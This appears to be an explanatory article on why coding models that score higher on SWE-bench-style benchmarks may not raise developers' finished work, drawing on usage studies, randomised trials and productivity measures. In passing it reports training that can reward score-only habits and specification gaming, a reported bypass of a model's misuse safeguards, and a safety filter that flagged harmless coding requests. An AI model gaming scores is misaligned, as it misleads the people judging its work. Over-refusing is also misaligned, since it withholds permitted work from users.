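# Why a newer coding model can score higher on benchmarks without making developers more productive

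## What does a coding benchmark score measure, and what would count as productivity?

Companies that sell AI coding models usually release each new model with its scores on software engineering benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks graded automatically. A new model can score ten or more points higher than the previous one, yet the people who switch to it may finish about as much work as before. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) found this for several Anthropic models. To understand how both can be true, we need to know what the score counts, what "work" could mean, and how many steps lie between them.

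### Agents and harnesses

A language model on its own only produces text. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it judges the task done. The software around the model that makes this possible, called the harness, consists of its tools, standing instructions, memory handling and settings. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI. The harness builds a prompt from its instructions, a list of tools, a few facts about the user's machine and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can set off hundreds of these rounds. The prompt grows each time, and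 a model can take in only so much text at once, so the harness must condense the history when it gets too long. The loop stops when the model replies without requesting a tool. The user can then answer, and the conversation so far goes into the next prompt.

An agent's benchmark score measures the model and its harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) notes that Claude 3.7's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% on the same tasks with a custom harness.

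### One task from start to finish

The tasks come from SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from the public records of GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. Users report bugs and request features there in short texts called issues. A developer who wants to change the code opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change with a description. A reviewer, who in a small project is often the same developer, then either merges it into the project or closes it.

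Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests, the small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. Then they ran those tests on the code before and after each change, and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

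One task that Brand and Denain describe comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The issue reports a simple fault and suggests a fix, and the human developer's pull request changed five lines. An agent attempting this task receives the issue text and a snapshot of the whole project from before the fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes how the research group runs such tasks today. The agent works in a Linux environment with no network access, and has one tool for running commands and two for editing files. The prompt contains the issue, the tools, a limit on how much text the model may process, and an instruction not to change the tests. Epoch AI also deletes the project's later history from the environment, because that history contains the human solution.

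When the agent stops, a script runs automatic tests on the changed code that the agent has not seen. At least one of these tests failed on the old code and passes with the human fix, so it shows whether the bug is gone. The others (a median of 51 per task) passed before and must still pass, so a repair that breaks something else does not count. A task is resolved only if every test passes. The resolve rate, which is the number in a release announcement, is the share of tasks resolved. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) points out that "resolved" means the benchmark accepts the run, and leaves open whether the project's maintainers would accept the change.

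### Three versions of the benchmark

*Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) reports that some of the original SWE-bench tasks, which came from raw GitHub issues, had tests so specific that a correct solution could fail them, while others had descriptions too vague to act on. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team therefore had 93 developers screen the tasks, three per task, and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. These tasks are more reliable but also easier. The annotators judged that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them, and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django.

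Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro*. They excluded trivial edits and took 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, including private code they bought from startups. Of these tasks, 731 are public, 858 are kept secret to check for overfitting, and 276 come from the startups. Because the larger tasks needed more explanation, human writers added a list of requirements to each and, where the tests depend on them, the exact names of the functions to create. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark therefore tests the ability to carry out a change that someone has described in detail, but not the ability to work out what an unclear request means.

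| | Tasks | Source | Human solution | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 12 Python projects | 33 lines in 1.7 files on average | Issue text, project snapshot |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | The same 12 projects | Averages of 5 to 14 lines for nine tasks in ten | The same, after screening for clarity |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 public, 1,865 in all | 41 projects in several languages | 107 lines in 4.1 files on average | Rewritten issue, requirements, sometimes function names, project snapshot |

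Evaluators run all three through the API. A program sends the model one complete task, and no person is there to answer questions midway, notice that the agent has misread the request, or change their mind after seeing the result. In Bolin's example of a Codex session, the user looks at a finished diagram and replies that it lacks a bike shed. A benchmark run doesn't allow for that reply because it scores the first answer. The resolve rate also doesn't measure how long the agent took or how much effort a person would need to check its code.

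### Training and saturation

The format that makes these tasks easy to mark also makes them useful for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scorer gives each attempt a number, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones. The scorer can be a set of hidden tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this kind of training on SWE-bench-style tasks as a way to teach agents to explore a codebase and plan, as well as write code. The training can teach a model real skills, but it can also teach habits that only help it score well.

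Scores have risen fast. Claude 2, the best model in the 2023 paper, resolved 1.96% of the original tasks, although it had no agent loop and worked from files that a search system picked for it. On SWE-bench Verified, according to Anthropic, models went from 40% to over 80% in a year. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to their practical ceiling that they no longer distinguish between models. That ceiling can lie below 100% because some tasks are faulty; Brand and Denain estimate that 5 to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic regards a score of 94% on GPQA Diamond, a science test, as saturated. A training reward can also saturate, because once nearly every attempt gets full marks, the training procedure has no better attempts to favor.

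### Four ways to count productivity

Most people first think of productivity as time per task, comparing how long a job takes with the agent and without it. Researchers can measure this in an experiment, but the result depends on which jobs they time, because people rearrange their day once part of their work takes less time. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, gives an example. An engineer spends four hours a day on documents and four on pull requests, and each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The engineer still spends four hours on each activity, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

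- Timed on the old day's tasks, eight hours of work now takes six, a gain of 33%.
- Timed on the new day's tasks, what would have been twelve hours of work takes eight, a gain of 50%.
- If the value of a day is √(documents × pull requests), it rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, a gain of 41%.

The gap widens as the speedup grows. If pull requests that took five hours now take one, the same three figures are 67%, 200% and 124%. If people choose their tasks sensibly, timing the work they now do with AI overstates the benefit, and timing their old work understates it. Workers' own estimates also show a smaller gain in value than in speed. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median reported gain was 3x in speed and between 1.4x and 2x in value, depending on how the question was worded.

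Merged pull requests are easier to count, and they come from work that developers chose for themselves. A merge records that somebody considered a change good enough to keep, but that person is often the one who made it. In Hua's sample, developers merged 95% of their own pull requests themselves. A merged pull request can also be anything from a typo fix to a month's work. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Microsoft measures its developers, stresses that merged pull requests cover only part of a developer's job. A team can merge quickly and still be slow if requirements are unclear or finished code waits for permission to go live. In the first two months of remote work in 2020, pull requests per developer at Microsoft rose by more than 20%, while 78% of developers reported feeling burned out.

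Another possible measure is how long accepted code lasts, since code that someone has to rewrite a week later was a poor gain. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests and compared how soon agent-written and human-written lines were modified. Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, an agent that works on its own, the result depended on the statistical method. Its code appeared shorter-lived in 15 of 22 analyses when each line was treated as independent, but in only 3 of 22 when the analyses allowed for lines in the same project changing together. Even a perfect survival figure would be ambiguous, because a line may change to accommodate a new feature or stay unchanged because nobody uses it.

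Employers ultimately care about the value delivered. METR's survey defined it as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". Microsoft's nearest equivalent is the time from the first plan for a piece of work until customers have it. Both are closer to what employers care about than a count of merges, but they are harder to use, because METR's definition relies on self-report and Microsoft's measure needs records that most organizations lack. It is also hard to work out the value of output after the fact. An interviewee in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) worked at an organization where AI-written code was growing from about four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month, and could not estimate the monetary value of any of it.

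### From score to finished work

A higher score can raise any of these measures only if four conditions hold: the score reflects skill, the skill matches the user's tasks, the product delivers that skill, and the finished code leads to finished work. The gain can disappear if any condition fails, and we cannot tell which one failed from an unchanged count of merged pull requests.

A model's score can rise without an improvement in skill if the tests are faulty or if the answers were in its training data (contamination). Brand and Denain rate the contamination risk for SWE-bench Verified as high, since all of its code and issues are public and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. OpenAI dropped that benchmark in February 2026, saying it no longer measured the ability of the best models.

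A higher score may also reflect genuine skill at tasks the user rarely needs. Shayanfar and colleagues compared 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks by how widely the change spreads across the project, how much code it adds relative to what it removes, and how central the affected code is. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these measures, including pairs with the same label. For example, "feature implementation" means adding new functions or classes in one benchmark and modifying existing functions in another. A company's own backlog probably differs from any benchmark at least as much as the benchmarks differ from each other. Microsoft (2026) argues that training widens this gap, because models learn the format of resolving an issue in a repository faster than they learn to build a feature with a team's internal libraries and conventions. Results on SWE-Bench Pro are consistent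 with this argument: in 2025 GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of those from the startups' private code. But the private tasks may be harder, and contamination of the public ones would produce the same pattern.

People use the model through a product, whose harness may differ from the one used for the published score. DeepSeek reported 57.6% on SWE-bench Verified for a version of its R1 model, but Epoch AI got 33% from the same version with different tools. A product also comes with its own usage limits and speed, as Hua notes, and a resolve rate measures neither.

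Even good code still has to be accepted by maintainers, who would reject roughly half of the test-passing changes that METR (2026) studied. Those changes all came from 2024 and 2025 agents. Houck and colleagues also estimate that writing code takes only about 15% of a developer's day, or 25 to 30% with testing and debugging. If an assistant cuts the time for writing code by 56%, the largest figure they cite for certain tasks, it frees about 8% of the day.

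METR (2026) gives a formula for when people can shift their time toward work that now takes less effort. If coding took a share β of working time before AI, and code output grows by a factor of M, total output grows by a factor of M^β, provided the new lines are as good as the old ones. For researchers who spent half their time coding, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the output. With Microsoft's 15% as the share, eight times as much code gives about 1.4 times the output.

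## Do developers finish more work after switching to a higher-scoring model?

Testing whether a higher-scoring model leads to more finished work requires changing the model while keeping the developers and their projects the same. Ordinary usage records don't allow this, because developers choose their own models and may keep the strongest one for their hardest work. In Hua's data from seven Wednesdays in July and August 2026, developers merged 91.7% of the pull requests that named Claude Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those that named Claude Fable 5, which scores higher on benchmarks. Most of that difference came from who used each model and on which projects. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same repository (where a project keeps its code on GitHub), it shrank to 0.9 points, which could easily be chance.

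### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A government order made a better comparison possible. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12, after Amazon researchers reported a way around the model's safeguards against misuse in hacking, the United States imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationalities in real time, so it withdrew the model from everyone and restored it on July 1. The timing of the withdrawal and return was unrelated to how users' work was going.

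Most Fable 5 users fell back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro and Opus 4.8 scores 69.2%, a gap of 10.8 points. The public benchmark has only 731 tasks, so the gap is uncertain, and Hua estimates its 95% interval at about 6.4 to 15.2 points. A 95% interval is roughly the range of values that fit the data well. When it includes zero, researchers call the result not statistically significant.

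Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default adds a line with the model's name to the code changes it saves. Some developers let that line into the description of the pull request, where Hua could search for it. This gave two groups:

- 297 Fable 5 users, who had each opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension
- 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 between late May and mid-July and had never named Fable 5

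Before the release, the Fable 5 users merged 92.7% of their pull requests within seven days, and a sample of the comparison group merged 91.5%. The median developer in each group opened about 35 pull requests in those two weeks.

Hua used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fable 5 users merged 95% of their pull requests while they had the model and 92% after they lost it. Summer holidays or a GitHub outage could have caused some of that drop. If the comparison group's merge rate fell by 2 points over the same dates, then shared causes explain 2 of the 3 points, and the loss of Fable 5 explains the remaining 1. This reasoning holds only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the suspension.

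Hua applies this to individual pull requests with a regression, which in words is:

merged = developer + day + β₀ × before release + β₁ × first three days + β₃ × after return + error

The left side is 1 if the developer merged the pull request within seven days and 0 otherwise. The developer term accounts for lasting differences between people, such as a habit of merging nearly everything they open. The day term accounts for anything that affected everyone on a given date. The three β terms apply only to Fable 5 users, and each compares one period with the suspension. The effect of having access to Fable 5 is the average of β₁ and β₃, so the estimate uses both the loss of the model and its return.

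That effect was +1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Hua repeated the analysis with other weightings, samples and definitions of the outcome, and the estimates stayed between −0.1 and +3.7. Only one was statistically significant, at +3.6 points (+0.1 to +7.1). It covered all the developers' pull requests, including those that didn't name a model, and gave each developer equal weight. One barely significant result among more than a dozen such checks isn't surprising.

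The remaining term, β₀, checks the method. It compares the weeks before the release with the suspension, and it should be close to zero because nobody had Fable 5 in either period. The estimate was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which is compatible with zero but larger than the effect Hua was trying to measure. Hua therefore can't distinguish an effect of a point or two from no effect using the suspension alone.

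### Five ordinary upgrades

Hua also followed developers through five model upgrades between April and September 2026, comparing their pull requests in the week before each release with those in the week after. The comparison covers 15,442 pull requests from 1,208 developers, counting developers once for each upgrade they switched to. A single upgrade is too noisy to judge alone, since detecting a 3-point change would take roughly 650 to 1,500 developers who switched.

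| Upgrade | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro (points) | Developers who switched | Change in seven-day merge rate (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 10.9 | 115 | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 4.9 | 113 | −0.1 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 10.0 | 404 | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 10.7 | 458 | −1.7 (−5.9 to +2.6) |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 18.1 | 118 | −3.5 (−7.8 to +0.9) |
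| All five combined | | 1,208 | −0.9 (−1.9 to +0.2) |

The merge rate did not rise after any of the releases. When Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same repository, the combined drop was 1.2 points, which was just statistically significant (interval −2.3 to −0.02). This is weak evidence that newer models are worse, because developers who kept using another model also had slightly lower merge rates after most releases, and a fault in Claude Code overlapped with the week after the Opus 4.7 release. Relative to the developers who did not switch, the change was −1.1 points, with a wider interval that includes zero (−3.1 to +0.9).

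The number of merged pull requests per week barely changed either. Over six upgrades (these five and an earlier one in February), developers who switched merged 2.4% more per week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. There was no reliable comparison group for weekly output during the suspension, but the Fable 5 users did not visibly slow down. They opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after the model came back.

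### Could the merge rate have risen?

One objection is that the merge rate had little room to rise. In the week before an upgrade, the developers who switched merged 94.5% of their pull requests within seven days, and 84% of those developers merged all of theirs. A perfect model could have raised the rate by only 5.5 percentage points, all of it from the other 16% of developers.

Hua answers with outcomes that had more room to change. Developers merged about 77% of pull requests within an hour of opening them, and that share changed by +0.8 points after the upgrades (−2.1 to +3.8). Among developers who had at least one unmerged pull request before the upgrade, those who switched changed by −1.3 points relative to those who didn't (−6.9 to +4.3). The number of pull requests merged per week has no upper limit. These replies help, but less than they seem to. Half of merged pull requests go through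 within half an hour of opening, so the one-hour share mostly depends on how soon somebody clicks merge. The estimate for developers with unmerged work is imprecise, with an interval eleven points wide.

A more serious problem is that the developers who opened the pull requests did 95% of the merging themselves. Hua checked a sample of 2,019 pull requests for approvals, and 90% had none from any other account. Someone who spends an hour repairing the agent's code before merging it therefore leaves the same record as someone who merges a flawless first attempt. If the agent fails and the developer gives up before opening a pull request, there is no record of the failure. Hua accepts part of this criticism, and writes that the estimates are too small if models differ mainly when somebody else reviews the work.

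Automated checks give better evidence because they don't depend on the developer's opinion. Many projects run tests and builds on every pull request. In the upgrade data, 19% of the pull requests with such checks had at least one failure, so a better model could have lowered that share. It changed by +0.3 percentage points after the upgrades (−1.4 to +2.0). Hua also counted how often developers later undid a merged change. In the suspension data, they undid 0.30% of the pull requests naming Fable 5 and the same share of those naming Opus 4.8, but only 17 were undone in total, too few to reveal a difference.

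Another weakness is that the Fable 5 users did not fully return to Fable 5. In its first three days, 82% of their pull requests in the main sample named it. During the suspension under 1% did, and after July 1 only 27% did. Labelling explains part of that shortfall, since another 34% had a Claude line with no model name, mostly because of one developer's custom footer. But people also had reasons to use the model less. Subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it. Hua says that rule ended on July 7, but Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes a notice from Anthropic that extends it through July 19, four days after Hua's data end. The restored model also had a stricter safety filter, which Anthropic acknowledges flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, so some of the July work attributed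 to Fable 5 may have come from the older model.

Hua scales the estimate to correct for low use. The share of pull requests naming Fable 5 averaged 54 points higher in the two periods with access than during the suspension. Dividing the effect of access by 0.54 gives about +2.7 points for each pull request that used the model (interval −2.6 to +8.0). Comparing the same developers' Fable 5 pull requests directly with their other ones also gives +2.7 (−0.7 to +6.1), but the developers chose which model to use for each task.

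The suspension estimate also uses only about 7% of the Fable 5 users' pull requests, and only about 1% of all merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description. We don't know which agent, if any, wrote the code in the Fable 5 users' other pull requests. Some developers may have moved their harder tasks to another company's agent during the suspension. Hua reran the analysis on every pull request these developers opened and got +0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3). But only 14% of those pull requests named Fable 5 in its first days and 2% after its return, so this estimate would be close to zero even if the model helped a great deal.

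Finally, the study did not measure how long developers spent on each task. If a better model cuts an afternoon's task to an hour, the developer still merges one pull request, and the data change only if the developer uses the saved time to complete more of them. The time from opening a pull request to merging it did not change significantly, but developers do most of the work before they open one. Hua replies that only a randomised trial could measure time saved. Such trials also have faults, because participants may ignore the tool they were given and often work on tasks that the researchers set.

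Taken at face value, the intervals rule out a gain of more than about 4 points in the merge rate from access to Fable 5, and of more than 0.2 points after an average upgrade (or 0.9 relative to developers who did not switch). Hua's interval for output is less restrictive, and would allow a developer who merges 20 pull requests a week to merge 22 with the new model. Hua found no increase in merged work but can rule out only a large one, so the title, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, is somewhat stronger than the data.

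### A research task on which the newer model saved hours

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small trial of the kind that Hua's study could not replace. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave each of them eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on new data.) Those with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

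Random assignment rules out differences in who chooses which model, and this study measures the outcome that pull request records lack. One reason the newer model looks so much better here is that the models' benchmark scores are further apart. Opus 4.6 scored 53.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, 26.6 points behind Fable 5, which is about two and a half times the gap in the suspension study.

The task also matters. A script can nearly always run a little faster, so a clever idea can directly improve the result, whereas a 94% merge rate leaves little room for improvement. A post on the forum LessWrong, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, covers a similar challenge, in which models try to speed up the training of a small image classifier. Fable 5 came up with new ideas, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made small adjustments to an existing solution, above all by shortening the training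 from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Fable 5 therefore also has an edge on this kind of problem over the model that Hua's developers fell back to.

A third difference is between the time a developer spends working and the time a task takes to finish. In *Vibe Check*, a review of the later Fable 5.1, Parrott and Shipper (2026) recall the first Fable as the most powerful coding model they had tested up to then, but slow and hard to understand. A slow agent can need little attention from its user and still deliver the result late. If METR's count of active human time leaves out the periods when the agent runs alone, 4.4 hours of work may have taken considerably longer from start to finish.

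METR published the pilot as a research note, a format that gets less review than its main research posts. A single task also can't represent a developer's week. Still, the comparison gives good reason to think a newer model can save a lot of time on some demanding work.

### Thirteen models and 500 office workers

The evidence that compares many models comes from work other than coding. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested 13 language models with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, each of whom was given one of the models or no AI at all. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a report on a company's expansion, analysing a statistical test and making slides. Each task paid $15, and the pay doubled if an expert rated the result at least 5 out of 7.

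For each additional year of model progress, people finished about 8% faster, or two minutes on a 25-minute task. The gain was 10.7% a year on analysis and writing. On tasks that needed several steps in other software, such as building a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain was 4.8% and not statistically significant. Participants had only a text chat, so the model could not open the spreadsheet or send the email itself. The 4.8% figure may therefore not apply to coding agents that can use other software, even though the multi-step tasks seem closer to their work.

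Merali's effect is still much smaller than the one in METR's pilot. Anthropic released Fable 5 four months after Opus 4.6. At Merali's rate, four months of progress would save a little under 3% of working time, while the METR participants saved 45%. The models, tools and professions all differ, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. But a better model can contribute much less to a half-hour office task than to a full day of open-ended optimisation.

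Merali also had experts grade the quality of what the models produced alone on the analysis and writing tasks. Those grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. When people worked with the models, the average was about 4.35 whichever model they used. People improved the drafts from weak models but made those from the strongest models worse, even though handing in the latter unchanged would usually have earned the bonus. Merali suggests that people can improve a draft only when it is slightly better than their own work, and that they settle for a fixed standard instead of trying to get the best possible result from the tool.

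If something similar happens in coding, a model's score could rise for years without any change in what its users deliver. But better models did improve people's work in an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators, also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024). A tenfold increase in training compute made the translators 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators. Whether a better model improves the finished work seems to depend on the task and the person's skill.

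### Easy tasks and hard tasks

New models may improve mainly on hard tasks while developers mainly give them easy ones, which would reconcile most of these results. The invented figures below show how large the effect of this mismatch could be.

| | Old model succeeds | New model succeeds | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 97% | 97.5% | 0.5 |
| Hard tasks | 40% | 60% | 20 |
| Benchmark: half easy, half hard | 68.5% | 78.75% | 10.25 |
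| A user's work: 90% easy, 10% hard | 91.3% | 93.75% | 2.45 |

The same improvement adds more than ten points to the benchmark score but less than two and a half to the user's success rate, because the models differ on a smaller share of the user's tasks. The benchmark score is still accurate for the tasks it covers, and nobody has cheated.

Counting successes also understates the benefit of completing hard tasks. Suppose an easy task saves the user one hour and a hard one saves eight. Out of 100 tasks, the old model completes 87.3 easy and 4 hard ones, saving 119 hours. The new model completes 87.75 easy and 6 hard ones, saving 136 hours. The number of finished tasks rises by less than 3%, but the hours saved rise by 14%. A study that weights every pull request equally, as Hua's main analysis does, would measure only the smaller increase.

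The invented numbers easily fit the real ones for the suspension. Fable 5's share of pull requests was 54 points higher when people had access to it, and 54% of 2.45 is 1.3 points, almost the same as Hua's +1.4. The interval is nearly six points wide, so that close a match is mostly luck. An increase of just under 3% in finished tasks is also well within the interval for weekly merged pull requests.

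The upgrades are a harder test because every pull request in the second week came from the new model. With the success rates in the table, a user whose work includes a share h of hard tasks gains 0.5 + 19.5h points. Even a user with no hard tasks would gain 0.5 points, which is above the upper end of Hua's interval for the change in merge rate, 0.2 points. The more generous comparison, with developers who did not switch, allows a gain of up to 0.9 points, which would mean that hard tasks make up about 2% of the work. So either developers give the agent almost no hard tasks, or the merge rate is a poor measure of how often the agent succeeds. The second is very likely true as well, since developers can repair or discard failed attempts before anyone else sees them.

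Other evidence supports the first half of the explanation, that newer models outperform older ones on hard work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, reports results from the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI systems can complete whole freelance projects. Of the two models in Hua's suspension study, Opus 4.8 succeeded on 8.3% of the projects and Fable 5 on 16.1%. The projects range from architecture and video to web applications, so the results are evidence about difficult work in general more than about coding.

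The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a similar experience with later models. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), he judges Fable 5.2 not noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. This is one user's opinion, but it matches what the explanation predicts for someone who uses both models.

Hua cites an older study that found more contributions to open-source Python packages after GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, received a new model in June 2022. Models at the time still failed at many everyday tasks, so an upgrade could have made them better at tasks people were already giving them. The study compared Python projects with projects in another language, R, so it doesn't show whether the same developers did more.

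### Which tasks do developers hand over?

Hua supports the other half of the explanation with two December 2025 studies of what people delegate. In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, people said they mostly gave Claude tasks that were easy to check and where a mistake would do little harm. More than half said they could fully hand off only 0 to 20% of their work. Huang and colleagues likewise found that experienced developers gave agents simple, clearly described tasks.

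Both studies support the idea, but they predate every model in Hua's comparison. Agents have become much better since then, and people may have become bolder about using them. The survey figure also covers only work that people could hand off completely, and they may use agents for much harder tasks while watching them closely. Anthropic's staff are also not typical users, although they probably delegate more than most.

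Hua's data contain no sign that developers gave a new model harder work after upgrading. Compared with developers who didn't switch, those who did wrote descriptions that were 75 characters shorter (−199 to +49), from a median of about 1,270. They mentioned practically the same number of files, and the share of pull requests labelled as new features changed by −0.9 points (−3.6 to +1.8). These measures are rough, since a very difficult bug can have a short description. The data also compare only the week before the switch with the week after, so they will miss most of the benefit if people take months to learn what a new model can do and start delegating harder tasks.

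The study's data on pull request size is some evidence against the idea that developers hand over small jobs. The sampled pull requests were split by whether they named Fable 5, and among those with size data, the median number of changed lines was 107 in one group and 114 in the other. By that measure, the developers' tasks were about as large as those in SWE-Bench Pro and much larger than the typical task in SWE-bench Verified.

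Larger tasks aren't necessarily harder, since a hundred lines of routine code, documentation or generated files can be far easier than a five-line repair in an unfamiliar project. Hua also warns that the size data are too noisy to show whether Fable 5 got larger tasks. The high merge rate doesn't show how hard the tasks were either, because we would expect it if the tasks were easy, but also if developers kept correcting the agent until they were happy with the result. To separate these explanations, a researcher could give the old and new models the same sample of developers' real requests and compare how often each succeeds without human help.

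## How much time do coding agents save at all, and why is it hard to measure?

Researchers still disagree about how much time a coding agent saves over working without AI, so it is hard to say how much time one model saves over another. Their estimates range from a loss of time to a threefold gain in speed, and much of that range comes from differences in what they measured.

### METR's 2025 trial

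The loss comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which reports a randomised trial at METR with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards. The developers listed bug fixes, features and other work they wanted to do anyway, and split up anything that would take more than two hours. A simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

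Tasks took an average of 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%, after adjusting for how long the developers had expected each task to take. The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics predicted a saving of 39%, and those in machine learning predicted 38%.

Developers could misjudge the time AI saved so badly because estimating it requires guessing how long the same task would have taken without AI, and nobody does the same task both ways. The trial also relied on self-reports, but only of how long each task had taken. The coin toss made the guess unnecessary because the researchers could compare many tasks done with AI to many done without it.

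Someone who believes a task took 80 minutes when it took 119 overstates their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the technical workers in METR's 2026 survey made the same error, their median reported gain of 3x would really be 2x. They may not have, since they had better tools and probably more practice. Even an accurate report of speed overstates the benefit if the person would have skipped the task without AI, as they might have with METR's example of an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data.

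The slowdown itself is now out of date. The models were far weaker than those of late 2026, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes and found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other nine. They also warned that the result might not hold for later models or other kinds of projects.

### Developers who would not work without AI

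METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) covers 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer.

| | Developers | Change in time per task with AI (interval) |
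|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time. METR's phrase "speedup of -18%" is easy to misread as a slowdown, but the figure is on the same scale as the +19% from the first trial, and METR presents it as some evidence that AI now helps. Both of the newer intervals include zero. The new developers gained less, which is odd because we would expect AI to help more in small, young projects than in huge ones that the developer knows very well. With intervals this wide, the difference may be due to chance.

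METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

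A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 5% on seven of them and by 80% on the other three, so it saves 27.5% overall. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 5%.

Time is also hard to measure when developers work on something else while an agent runs. Suppose a developer starts an agent on one task, works on another for an hour and then checks the result. If the developer counts that hour toward both tasks, the agent looks slower than it was. If they count it only toward the second, the first task seems to have taken almost no time, although it took an hour to finish. Several participants told METR that this made it hard to report their hours.

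METR concludes that the true saving was probably larger than its estimates, and that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases the second conclusion mostly on conversations with participants, and calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. Some of the other problems could have made the estimates too high. Once they had agents, developers chose more tasks that AI does well, and some said the quality of the finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a speedup of about 20% using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour high values, which is useful but far below what many developers report.

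### Evidence from companies

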